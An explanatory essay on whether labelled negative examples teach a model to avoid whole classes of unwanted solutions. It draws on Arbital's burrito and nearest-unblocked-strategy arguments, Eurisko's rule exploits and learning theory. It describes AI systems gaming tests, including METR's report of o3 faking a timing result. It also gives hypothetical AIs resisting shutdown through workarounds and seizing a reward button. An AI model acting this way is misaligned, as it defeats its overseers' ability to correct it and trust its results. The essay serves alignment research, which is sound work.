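# Can labelled negative examples teach a model to avoid a whole class of unwanted solutions?

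## What a negative example is and what it is asked to do

In machine learning, a negative example is a training case labelled as outside the category that a system should learn. For a program learning to recognise birds, the negative examples are pictures of other things. Developers also use negative examples to correct an AI system's behaviour. Suppose a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision, is told to repair a faulty program until it passes its tests, and the agent edits the tests instead. This is an *unwanted solution*, one that meets the stated objective in a way the designers reject. The developer can label it as wrong and train the agent on that label. But there are many other ways to fake a passing test, and nobody has a full list of them, so the training needs to make the agent avoid those as well as the one that was labelled. *Coverage* is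 the share of the whole class, including unseen members, that the system avoids after training.

### The burrito problem

Arbital is an online encyclopaedia with many entries on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Its page *Conservative concept boundary* describes a thought experiment in which an AI must make a real burrito that is safe to eat. The AI is trained on five labelled burritos, all safe to eat, and five things labelled as not burritos, none of which contains botulinum toxin. The simplest rule separating the two groups therefore doesn't need to mention poison, so if the AI looks for that rule, its sixth burrito could satisfy the rule and still be lethal.

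The natural repair is to add a poisoned burrito to the training data with a negative label. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes this as the developer's burden under this way of learning. If the poison is botulinum, the old rule now fails on a labelled case, so the system has to change it. It might add "not poisonous", or it might add "no botulinum toxin", which fits the labels just as well but allows a burrito laced with ricin, a poison from castor beans. If the developer labels a ricin burrito too, one containing radioactive iodine-131 may still pass. Arbital presents each of these steps as a possibility, without experimental evidence.

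The standard vocabulary for such cases appears in Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*. An *instance* is any single case the system could have to judge, here anything a kitchen could produce. A *concept* is a set of instances, or equivalently a function c that equals 1 for every instance in the set and 0 for all others. A positive example is an instance x with c(x) = 1, and a negative example is one with c(x) = 0. A *hypothesis* h is a rule that assigns 1 or 0 to every possible instance. The learner searches for a hypothesis with h(x) = c(x) for all x, but can check this only on labelled instances. *Generalisation* is how the chosen hypothesis classifies the unlabelled ones.

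What labelled examples can teach depends heavily on what the instances are. Two burritos can look identical in photographs even if only one contains poison. If the instances are photographs, no number of labels will distinguish the two burritos, so Arbital proposes that the rule cover the burritos themselves, which cause what the camera records.

Arbital also has a version of the problem with numbers, where the rival rules are easier to see. The positive examples are 3, 5, 13 and 19, and the negative examples are 4, 14 and 28. At least four rules fit all seven labels, and they part company on numbers that have none:

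| Rule | 7 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | yes | no |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | no | no | no |

The burrito labels could also fit several different rules. "A filled tortilla", "a filled tortilla without poison", "a filled tortilla without botulinum" and "one of these five objects" could all sort the original ten items correctly.

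Mitchell's running example has 96 possible days, which differ in six features such as sky and wind. The concept to be learned is the set of days on which a man called Aldo enjoys his water sport. There are 2^96 possible sets, about 8 × 10^28. After ten days are labelled, 2^86 sets, about 8 × 10^25, are still consistent with the labels.

The ricin burrito has no label. Each remaining rule that accepts it can be paired with one that rejects it and classifies everything else the same way. Both rules in a pair fit the existing labels, so exactly half of the remaining rules accept the ricin burrito. A new negative label on the botulinum burrito eliminates half of the remaining rules, but the rules in each pair classify that burrito the same way, so the label either keeps both or eliminates both. The rules that are left are still evenly split on ricin. For a learner that treats every rule alike,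 a negative label gives no information about any other case.

Every useful learner favours some rules over others. Mitchell calls the assumptions behind this preference the learner's *inductive bias*. Together with the labels, they would make its classifications of new cases follow by logic. Take a learner limited to rules that either fix a value for a feature or leave that feature open, such as "sunny and warm, whatever else". There are 973 such rules. Four labelled days rule out all but six, and those six agree about some days the learner has not seen. But no rule of this kind can express "sunny or cloudy", so if that is what Aldo likes, the learner will be confidently wrong about some days. In the same way, whether a label on botulinum also teaches the learner to reject ricin depends on whether its bias groups the two together.

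### Five forms of negative example

Outside the textbook, several quite different training methods go by the name of learning from negative examples. For the agent that edited its tests, a developer could supply any of the following:

| Form | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|
| A 0 label for a classifier | A record of the edit, marked 0, to train a separate program that detects cheating |
| Restraint shown as the right reply | A record in which an agent with the same job leaves the tests alone and reports the fault |
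| The lower-ranked of two replies | Both records, with the edit ranked below the honest attempt |
| A negative reward | A penalty each time the agent edits a test during training |
| A document | An article which explains that editing tests to make them pass is cheating |

These forms have different training objectives. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines negative learning as reducing the likelihood of selected outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. It makes each reply y in that set more likely by minimising −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x. Negative learning reverses the sign and minimises log π(y | x). The lower-ranked reply and the penalised action are negative in this sense.

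An example of a model refusing or holding back is a positive example of the behaviour the developer wants. Training on a refusal makes its words more likely after that prompt. The harmful reply need not appear in the data, and the developer relies on the model to generalise from the refusal to other requests of the same sort. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a large set of such examples built at Anthropic. The researchers generated scenarios that gave an AI assistant a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a competing system's work, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Every transcript shows an AI doing the right thing, so these are negative examples only in the sense that the researchers chose the scenarios with unwanted behaviour in mind.

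Documents are even stranger as negative examples, because a model trained on a document learns to produce text like it, including the parts the document condemns. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a small language model on insecure code under headings such as "DO NOT USE" and then asked it for ordinary programs. It wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a model trained on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before any fine-tuning. Every output of the model trained with warnings also reproduced the warning. Training on prose descriptions of the flaws, without any code, still doubled the original rate to 33.3%.

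A single author did this work, using models of at most three billion parameters, far smaller than commercial systems. The rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests small samples, so the lack of a significant difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is weak evidence that the warning had no effect. The rise from 16.7% is much too large to attribute to small samples. It shows that a warning a human reader would understand at once can fail to keep a model from learning what it warns against, at least when the model is small.

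The table omits prompting, another use of negative examples in the literature. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) distinguishes it from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In prompting, the developer places bad examples in the model's input. This does not change the model's weights, so the effect does not outlast the prompt.

### Four questions in one

Four things determine whether a few labels can teach a system to avoid a whole class of unwanted solutions, and a favourable answer on one does not settle the others.

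The argument from twin rules shows that the labels cannot determine the class without assumptions about which rules are likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote much of Arbital's material on alignment, added in the discussion of the burrito page that training data may be ambiguous in ways its makers do not know about. The system would then lack the information to work out what the makers meant, however clever it was.

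One reply is to define the class by something other than the labels. In a comment on the burrito problem, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) distinguished two projects. In the first, a developer hopes that the AI will extend "burrito" to new cases in the intended way, and Christiano felt hopeless about this. In the second, "burrito" means whatever a certain judge would accept given enough time, where the judge is a process that someone can actually run. The class is then definite however few labels exist, and the system only has to predict the judge correctly. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that nobody could tamper with and that could catch poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano answered that the judge probably needs to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. If it inspects one burrito in a hundred, it can use fifty times the maker's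 resources on each inspection. The approach therefore depends on the judge instead of the labels, and Christiano granted that nobody yet had a strategy by which the judge would reliably win. He called this perhaps the biggest open problem for his approach.

Even if the labels and some reasonable assumptions together identify the right class, the learner may learn a different one. Stuart Armstrong's post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds a patch, a rule against breaking white vases, and the robot then breaks a blue one. Armstrong proposes that the robot should try to work out what general behaviour such patches are meant to prevent. He points out that even the first patch requires some generalisation, because it has to apply in every room and under any lighting.

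Which rule a learner picks depends partly on what it already knows. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of a language model on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers, then chose among the options in a multiple-choice test by comparing the likelihoods the two copies gave them. Correct answers alone raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. Adding wrong answers raised it to 81%, with most of the gain coming within the first few hundred. The most useful wrong answers were near misses, plausible but false, an idea Hamdan and Yuret trace to Patrick Winston's 1970 work. A poisoned burrito is a near miss in this sense, unlike a shoe. A few hundred wrong answers can hardly have taught the model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret infer that it already had the knowledge and the negative examples brought it out. Negative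 examples might also bring out a notion of poison or cheating that a model already has. However, their system only chooses among answers someone else has written, so the result is about classification and doesn't show how negative examples affect a model's own behaviour.

A model can correctly classify a solution as unwanted and still carry it out. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a fast numerical routine. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that would have measured the program's real running time. METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, instructions not to cheat had little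 effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. On some tasks, however, o3 consistently judged that its cheating was what the user wanted. Where it answered "no", it would have learned nothing new from further labels showing what counts as cheating. METR suspects that its tests resemble the settings in which models are trained to get high scores more than those in which they are trained to follow people's wishes.

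A model may learn to avoid unwanted behaviour in situations like those in its training data but not elsewhere. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios that closely resembled their own test, it misbehaved less on the test, but its results on a broader audit, kept separate from training, did not improve. They consider such training risky because it removes the symptom that would have alerted them to a problem. Anthropic later made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but still found concerning behaviour in new simulated settings. A developer who tests only on cases like the labelled ones will overestimate how much of the unwanted class the model avoids.

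Researchers tend to weigh these questions differently, and their views fall into three positions. The first is that a label rules out only the solution it marks, so a system under pressure to score well moves on to the nearest unlabelled one. The second is that a capable learner already has concepts such as poison and cheating, so it can infer the rule behind the labels from a handful of cases. The third is that developers do better to teach what they want and why, or to have the system stay close to approved cases (a "conservative concept"), than to keep collecting labelled failures.

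## The case that each label removes only what it shows

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the fullest case for this view in his entries for Arbital. He argues that a learner adds no more to its rule than the labels force it to, and that a system using the rule to choose its actions then looks for the highest-scoring solution the rule still allows. If both claims hold, the system is likely to choose an unwanted solution that the rule fails to exclude.

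### A clause for each fault

Suppose a learner picks the simplest rule that fits its labels, and each extra clause makes a rule less simple. The learner will then add a clause only to avoid misclassifying a labelled case. So in Arbital's burrito problem, a learner given a negative label for botulinum might still accept ricin. If solutions can go wrong in twenty unrelated ways and the labels show six of them, nothing in the labels leads the learner to exclude the other fourteen, even if a hundred more labels show the same six faults.

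The word "unrelated" is important to this argument. If one short clause excludes two faults, a label for either may teach a model to avoid both. "Poisonous" may need a long clause, although people tend to assume it is short because it is a single word. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that the set of non-poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape, which the human mind has flattened into one scale from safe to deadly. A learner that describes food by its chemistry would need a long rule to express "poisonous", and "no botulinum toxin" would be far simpler. For a learner that already had the concept of poison, the two clauses might be about equally simple. The argument therefore depends on which concepts are simple for the learner, and Yudkowsky expects the ones developers care about most to be complex.

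Yudkowsky's reason appears in Arbital's *Complexity of value*, which contrasts values with factual reasoning. A few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses that match the evidence, help answer almost any factual question. For example, evolution selected humans for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, yet their descendants worked out general relativity. Yudkowsky holds that no similarly small set of principles underlies human values. People value freedom, friendship, knowledge and many other things for their own sake, and nobody can derive the whole list from one item. An AI that handles several moral problems well may therefore fail on the next one.

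He illustrates the danger with an imaginary 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness. An AI that has 950 of the bytes might produce none of the value, for instance if the missing 50 contain the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the life. Labels cannot supply that requirement if every life in the training data, good or bad, belongs to a conscious person.

The byte counts are invented, and the claim that values have no short description is hard to test. Arbital supports the claim partly by pointing out that almost no 1,000-byte strings have a much shorter description. But human values are not a string chosen at random, and the same entry acknowledges that no general argument rules out every proposed simplification.

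### Patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a difficulty patch-resistant if most simple patches, whether labels, penalties or rules, would only move it somewhere else. A patch-resistant problem may still be solvable. Yudkowsky attributes most of the alleged cases to either instrumental convergence or the complexity of human values.

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to favour the same intermediate steps. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so an AI may resist shutdown even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. In Arbital's example, the developers of a self-modifying AI want a working shutdown button:

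| The developers' step | The AI's response |
|---|---|
| Write a shutdown function into its code | It deletes the function |
| Subtract a million points if it deletes the function or stops it from working | It lets the shutdown finish, having written another function that reboots it afterwards |
| Subtract a million points if it continues operating after the shutdown | It builds a separate agent to pursue its goal while it is technically off |

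The AI responds in all three ways because it achieves more of its goal if something keeps working on that goal. The patches discourage particular ways of keeping that work going but don't remove the AI's reason for doing so.

In the example for complex values, developers want an AI to do good. Doing good usually makes people happy, and happy people smile, so they build an AI that tries to increase smiling. The AI proposes using metal pins to fix people's lips in a smile. The developers change the target to the brain states that have normally produced smiles. The AI now has a reasonable concept of pleasure, and it proposes heroin. When they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes a genetic modification that would make the brain produce high levels of its own opiates. When they explain that people should experience events that naturally cause happiness, it proposes putting everyone in a simulation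 like the one in *The Matrix*.

In this chain, the goal is at fault. Smiles, pleasure and happy events ordinarily accompany a good life, but the plan that maximizes any one of them does not produce a good life. After each correction, a different strange plan scores highest. A better understanding of happiness would help here. Better understanding would help less with the shutdown button, because an AI can fully understand that its developers want it to stop and still score more by carrying on.

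Arbital compares the endless patches with AI researchers' past attempts to express causal reasoning in first-order logic. For example, a ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely, because an earthquake can also set off the alarm. Researchers had to keep adding special cases to capture such inferences in logic. Causal models, which record what causes what and with what probability, later produced all these inferences from one compact description.

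The comparison supports Yudkowsky's point that a growing list of exceptions suggests a missing structure. It also counts somewhat against him, since the list stopped growing once researchers found a better way to represent the problem. His pessimism about values also depends on the claim that values have no compact structure. He does not extend that claim to everything a developer might want, and he describes the central project of alignment as looking for a set of safety properties that do have a simple core.

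### The nearest unblocked strategy

Penalising a plan lowers its score without changing what made it attractive. Suppose an AI that seeks human happiness values giving people heroin at 90 points, giving them cocaine at 85 and running errands for them at 5. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin to −10, and cocaine then ranks first. Yudkowsky calls the replacement the *nearest unblocked strategy*, the unpenalised plan most similar to the blocked one. It probably scores well for the same reasons the blocked plan did.

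Arbital describes the process in rounds. In round *i* the AI has a scoring rule *U*ᵢ, and the best plan it can reach is *X*ᵢ, which the developers reject. They add a penalty *P*ᵢ, so the new rule is *U*ᵢ₊₁ = *U*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ, and the AI settles on an acceptable plan. Later the AI becomes more capable and can reach more plans. The best of these under the new rule, *X*ᵢ₊₁, resembles *X*ᵢ, changed just enough to avoid *P*ᵢ.

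The developers in Arbital's longest example penalise heroin, then a list of other drugs. When the AI starts looking for a drug that is not on the list, they write a rule against forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone. The AI then plans to have a separate machine do it. They extend the rule to machines, and the AI plans to pay people to do it. They extend the rule to people, and the AI plans an advertising campaign to make heroin use voluntary. They penalise that as well, and the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish for landladies. Each rule is broader than the one before it, but only in the respect that the last plan exploited, such as which drug, who gives it, or whether the recipient agrees.

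The AI behaves well after the last patch because it has not yet found a plan that its scoring rule rates higher. It then finds that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates, and by this time it is capable enough to prevent further edits. A test before that discovery would have found nothing wrong. How well the labels cover the plans a system can find today may therefore be a poor guide to how well they will cover its plans once it can find more.

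Yudkowsky expects this pattern only under certain conditions. The AI must choose actions for their consequences, or run some other search that can go from a blocked solution to a similar one. The domain must also be too rich for anyone to describe all the similar solutions. A ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses is safe because a developer can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Finally, the developers must lack an exact definition of success. Chess is rich, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so a chess program does not need an ever-longer list of forbidden moves. An early, weak program could still show the problem on a small scale. If it kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some odd reason, a ban might lead it to throw the queen onto the left edge.

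Arbital also points to people who obey the letter of a law. When a government bans a profitable practice, a similar one that barely complies often replaces it. The entry concedes that people are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, but they meet the conditions.

### Eurisko and the fleet game

In one historical case, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on up to 100 ships, and the rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, drew rules of thumb from the results and used them to alter the designs. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program won the national tournament in 1981 with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. Nearly all the other entrants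 brought about twenty ships with one huge gun each.

Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules and nothing fundamental about naval design. Under one rule, a hit cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough. It also included a tiny ship that no normal weapon could hit. If the fleet was losing, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would then in effect start again. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, the opponent surrendered without fighting.

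The tournament directors responded by prohibiting the repair of damaged ships, which made the tiny ship almost useless. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, describes two more rule changes. One stopped players from building fighters that carried themselves into battle and then threw away the extra equipment. The other slowed an exchange in which damaged warships swapped places with armed fuel ships at the rear. According to Lenat, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged to avoid reducing the fleet's agility. Eurisko won again in 1982.

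Lenat's account confirms that patching the rules did not stop the exploitation, but it gives less support to the idea that a blocked system moves to the *nearest* alternative. Most ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour, almost the reverse of the year before. The program kept its general rules of thumb, especially one that recommended nearly extreme designs, and these led it to a distant part of the design space. For a developer, this may be worse than a move to a similar design, because checking designs close to the banned ones would not have revealed the new winner.

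The case is also limited evidence about negative examples. The directors changed what was legal, and nobody trained Eurisko on designs labelled as unwanted. Lenat was trying to win, so neither he nor the program had any reason to respect the directors' intent. He also reviewed the results after every twelve hours or so of running, discarded ideas he thought were bad and claimed about 60% of the credit for the first victory. Eurisko contributed a broad search, and Lenat thought its lack of common sense helped it find designs that human players overlooked.

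Further rule changes did not end Lenat's winning run. Lenat told Johnson (1984), in an interview for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, that the directors had announced the final 1982 rules only about a week before the event. After he won again, they told him they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he withdrew.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

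A filter that catches nearly every unwanted solution can still fail almost every time if the system searches for the highest score. Suppose a system generates 10,000 solutions, of which 100 are unwanted. A filter trained on negative examples catches each unwanted solution with 95% probability and passes all the acceptable ones. On average, 9,905 solutions survive, 5 of them unwanted. If the system picks a survivor at random, it will choose an unwanted solution about 0.05% of the time.

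Now suppose that the unwanted solutions score higher than all the acceptable ones and that the system takes the top scorer. It will choose an unwanted solution whenever at least one gets past the filter. The probability that the filter catches all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the system fails about 99.4% of the time. Better filters help, but slowly:

| Chance of catching each unwanted candidate | Average number that survive | Random pick is unwanted | Top scorer is unwanted |
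|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.05% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.01% | 63.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.001% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

A wider search makes the system that takes the top scorer fail more often. With a 99.9% filter, its failure rate rises from 9.5% to about 63% when there are ten times as many candidates, 1,000 of them unwanted. The random picker's failure rate stays the same.

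These figures assume that the filter's errors are independent, so that missing one unwanted candidate doesn't change its chance of missing another. This is unlikely to be true of real filters. At one extreme, a filter might have a 95% chance of having learned the whole class and a 5% chance of having learned none of it. Each unwanted candidate still has a 95% chance of being caught, but the top scorer is unwanted only 5% of the time. If the 100 candidates fall into ten families of ten, and the filter catches or misses each family as a unit, the top scorer is unwanted about 40% of the time. Shared errors therefore lower the chance of failure on a given task, but they also make failures repeat, because a filter that never learned the class will miss it on every task.

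Errors can also follow a fixed pattern. A filter may catch the same 95 methods every time and miss the same five. Its coverage is still 95%, but the top scorer is now unwanted on every task. Yudkowsky's argument about simple rules predicts this kind of gap, because the filter would miss the methods that no label showed.

The assumption that unwanted solutions score highest matters just as much. An unwanted solution can do harm here only if it outscores the best acceptable candidate. With one such solution, the 95% filter fails 5% of the time. With ten and independent errors, it fails about 40% of the time. If unwanted solutions score no better than the rest, taking the top scorer is no riskier than picking at random. Cheating often scores well because it can skip the difficult part of a task. Eurisko, for example, once gave a steadily rising value to a rule of thumb that did nothing useful.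 Johnson relates that the rule looked for the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes the wider principle behind the calculation, which is that strong selection on an imperfect measure tends to favour options the measure overrates. In one of its examples, an agent has five actions worth $10 each, which it estimates with a standard deviation of $2, and five that would each lose $20, which it estimates with a standard deviation of $100. The estimates are unbiased, but if their errors are independent and normally distributed, the agent will choose a losing action about nine times in ten, because at least one of the five very uncertain estimates is likely to be much too high. A system that has learned from a few labels will be least certain about solutions unlike the labelled examples, so a search for the highest estimate will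 tend to favour those solutions.

Selecting on an imperfect measure can still turn out well. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample in which a measured quantity and a desired one are correlated and follow a joint normal distribution. Picking the highest measured value then gives less of the desired quantity than the measurement suggests, but probably still a lot of it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, however, cites a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible for the expected score to rise while the expected true value falls. Arbital's entry says that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse.

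### Which systems fit the argument

Paul Christiano agreed with much of the argument but doubted that it described systems people would build. In the discussion on Arbital, he described as "totally doomed" the plan to maximise some quantity and exclude bad solutions with improvised penalties. He expected reasonable developers to look for other designs, and saw the problem as a reason to avoid AI that pursues an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky replied that they might disagree about whether advanced AI will maximise anything over a rich space of options. He thought it would, even with Christiano's preferred design, an agent that does what its overseer would approve of.

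Present systems differ in how well they fit that description. A language model that writes a single reply draws it piece by piece from a probability distribution and does not compare finished plans, so it is closer to the random picker in the table. If a developer has the model write a thousand replies and keeps the one that a scoring program rates highest, the result for the top scorer is the better guide. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring actions more frequent over many attempts, falls somewhere between. According to Arbital, this kind of gradual improvement also implicitly searches a space and amplifies errors in the score. But the training can reinforce only what the model tries, so a loophole the model never finds does no harm. Coding agents trained against automatic tests probably come closest to Yudkowsky's picture, because they make many attempts and the tests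 only partly measure what the user wants.

The argument that each fault needs its own label fits small classifiers better than large language models. A small classifier trained from scratch on a few dozen labels has no concept of poison or cheating, and may well learn one fault at a time. Large language models are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which these concepts are common. For them, "no cheating" could be a simpler rule than a description of the particular trick in the labelled example, which would make the argument much weaker.

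That still leaves the problem with search. In METR's timing test, o3 cheated even though it could recognise that this was unwanted. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's shutdown example, the AI could work around each penalty even if it understood what its developers wanted.

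## The case that a learner can infer the rule behind the labels

In Stuart Armstrong's cleaning robot example, the owner eventually adds a patch for black vases with cloisonné enamel. A person would have realised long before then that the owner wants every vase left alone. If the robot can infer this too, a few labels may rule out far more than the cases they mark.

Armstrong also hoped for broader generalization, in which a system given enough patches on different subjects might work out a restriction that none of them mentions, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. He left open whether any set of patches would be rich enough for this, and whether the system might instead learn to manipulate the person writing them.

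### When the intended rule is the simpler one

In the discussion of Armstrong's proposal, one reader compared the robot to a child sweeping a shop. A child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break everything else. Another reader thought neural networks might avoid this mistake without a child's understanding. Image classifiers tend to classify new pictures well even when they have far more adjustable parameters than they need, and a rule with a loophole takes a more complex model than the same rule without one.

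The reply was that this works only if the unwanted rule is more complex than the intended one. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", so a preference for simplicity helps. But if people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits its experience will often be "get the button pressed", which gives an AI following it a reason to seize the button.

More labels of the same kind cannot eliminate the button rule, because the supervisor gives every label by pressing the button. The labels may even fit it better than the intended rule. If the supervisor judges 50 cases and approves one broken vase by mistake, the intended rule matches 49 of the labels and the button rule matches all 50.

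### Near misses

Patrick Winston's program of 1970 learned what an arch is from a few drawings of toy blocks, and negative examples did much of the work. Winston, in *Learning*, a lecture he gave at MIT in 2010, goes through the steps. The program first turns each drawing into a description that lists the blocks and the relations between them, such as "supports" and "touches". It then compares each new description with its current model of an arch:

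| What the teacher shows | Label | What the program concludes |
|---|---|---|
| A white brick resting on two upright bricks | Arch | This is the starting model |
| The same bricks, but the uprights don't support the third | Not an arch | The uprights must support the top |
| The first arch with its uprights pushed together | Not an arch | The uprights must not touch |
| An arch with a red top | Arch | The top may be white or red |
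| An arch with a blue top | Arch | The top may be any colour, if only three colours exist |
| An arch with a wedge on top | Arch | The top may be a brick or a wedge |

The two negative examples are *near misses*, each differing from the model in one kind of relation, so the program can attribute the negative label to that relation. If a negative example differed in five independent respects, any one or more of them could be the reason for the label, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible explanations. In Winston's scheme, the program always makes the model stricter after a near miss and looser after a new positive example.

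After these few steps, the program was supposed to recognise arches it had never seen. In *Heterarchy in the M.I.T. Robot*, Winston wanted the model to work for arches of other sizes and orientations, and for arches partly hidden behind other blocks.

Winston's program could learn so much from each drawing because its descriptions left out almost all detail. They did not record surface blemishes, and they treated height and material as unimportant. Two photographs of the same blocks would differ in thousands of pixels, so a near miss for Winston's program would not be one for a learner that compared pixels. Winston says a teacher needs to know what the student already understands and how the student learns. For an AI developer, this means knowing which features the system uses to compare two cases.

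A developer training a coding agent can create near misses by pairing two attempts at the same task that are identical except that one edits the tests. If the cheating attempt were also longer and in a different programming language, the agent could learn from the label to avoid long attempts or that language.

Near misses are less helpful for deciding how broadly to state the fault. A near miss involving botulinum, for example, doesn't show whether to forbid botulinum alone or every poison. Winston's program had to make the same choice when it saw the wedge. It had a hierarchy of categories that ran up through "block" and "toy" to "physical object", and it chose the narrowest one that included both a brick and a wedge. Such caution could be dangerous with poisons. Botulinum toxin and ricin are both proteins, so after seeing labels on both, a cautious learner might forbid only toxic proteins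 and still allow radioactive iodine.

A learner does not necessarily need a careful teacher. Winston describes a program by a friend at the University of Illinois that received all its positive and negative examples at once. It started with a description of one positive example and searched for changes that made the description match more of the positives and fewer of the negatives. According to Winston, it produced better descriptions of soybean diseases than those in the plant pathology books. This required a much larger search, since the program had to consider every change it could make at every point.

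### Labels from a helpful teacher

People learn more from an example if they believe somebody chose it to help them. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model this with Bayes' theorem. A learner's belief in a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d* is proportional to P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*), where P(*h*) is the learner's belief in *h* before seeing the data. P(*d* | *h*) is the probability of seeing those data if *h* is true, which depends on how the examples were chosen.

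In *weak sampling*, somebody picks one of *n* objects at random and then labels it. The chance of picking any object is 1/*n* under every hypothesis, so the label only eliminates hypotheses that contradict it. In *strong sampling*, somebody picks at random from the objects that belong to the concept. The chance of picking each member is 1/|*h*|, where |*h*| is the number of members, so each example favours smaller concepts.

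Perfors (2014) explains this *size principle* by noting that you are more likely to draw the red ball from a bag of two balls than from a bag of five. Or suppose there are 20 dogs, five of them Dalmatians, and somebody picks a "fep" at random and shows you a Dalmatian. The chance of picking that dog is 1/5 if "fep" means Dalmatian and 1/20 if it means dog, so the evidence favours "Dalmatian" by 4 to 1. If three random picks are all Dalmatians, the ratio rises to 4³, or 64, to 1. A learner who began by thinking "dog" ten times as likely would still prefer "dog" after one example but prefer "Dalmatian" after three.

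A helpful teacher does not pick at random. In the model that Shafto and colleagues use, the teacher prefers examples that will lead the learner to the right hypothesis, and the learner takes this into account:

P_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ P_learner(*h* | *d*)^α

P_learner(*h* | *d*) ∝ P_teacher(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*)

α controls how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. At α = 0, the teacher has no preference. Each formula depends on the other, because the teacher predicts a learner who reasons about the teacher. The recursive teaching dimension, from learning theory, is a related measure of how few examples such a pair would need.

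Experiments on people support the general idea, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) tested a Bayesian account of word learning on adults and children. As Spencer, Perone and colleagues describe the result, people who heard a new name for one Dalmatian applied it to all dogs, while people who heard it for three applied it only to other Dalmatians. Spencer and colleagues found that the effect did not hold when people saw the examples one after another instead of together. *Non-Bayesian noun generalization in 3- to 5-year-old children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2014) also challenges the Bayesian account.

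Xu and Tenenbaum ran another experiment to test whether it matters who chooses the examples. Everyone saw three labelled objects from the same narrow category. For some people, a knowledgeable teacher chose all three, while others picked two of the three themselves. Those with a teacher applied the new word more narrowly. The difference among the 14 adults was very large, about 1.5 standard deviations. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), Lewis and Frank reported five attempts to repeat the experiment. The first, with 195 adults in the final sample, found a difference of only 0.17 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Together, the five attempts confirmed an effect, but a smaller one than Xu and Tenenbaum had reported.

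A learner that assumes its examples were well chosen could help or hinder a developer who gives it a list of forbidden solutions. If it treats the list as a sample of what is forbidden (strong sampling), the size principle will favour the smallest class that contains everything on the list. Three labels on white vases would strengthen the rule "no white vases". Five labels on vases of different colours would favour "no vases", but they would also count against "nothing breakable". In a shop with 40 breakable objects, ten of them vases, those five labels would favour the narrower rule by 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1. Lewis and Frank mention a similar result with a toy that had several functions. Children discovered fewer of the other functions if a knowledgeable teacher had demonstrated the main one than if they had seen it by accident.

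Such conclusions are justified only if the developer chose the examples to be informative. Usually, the developer labels whatever went wrong. The robot's owner wrote a rule about white vases because the robot happened to hit one, so the robot can't infer anything about plates from their absence from the list. A developer who wants the learner to infer a broad rule should look for failures that have little in common apart from the fault. A method called Rapid Response generates variations on harmful requests that have already been observed.

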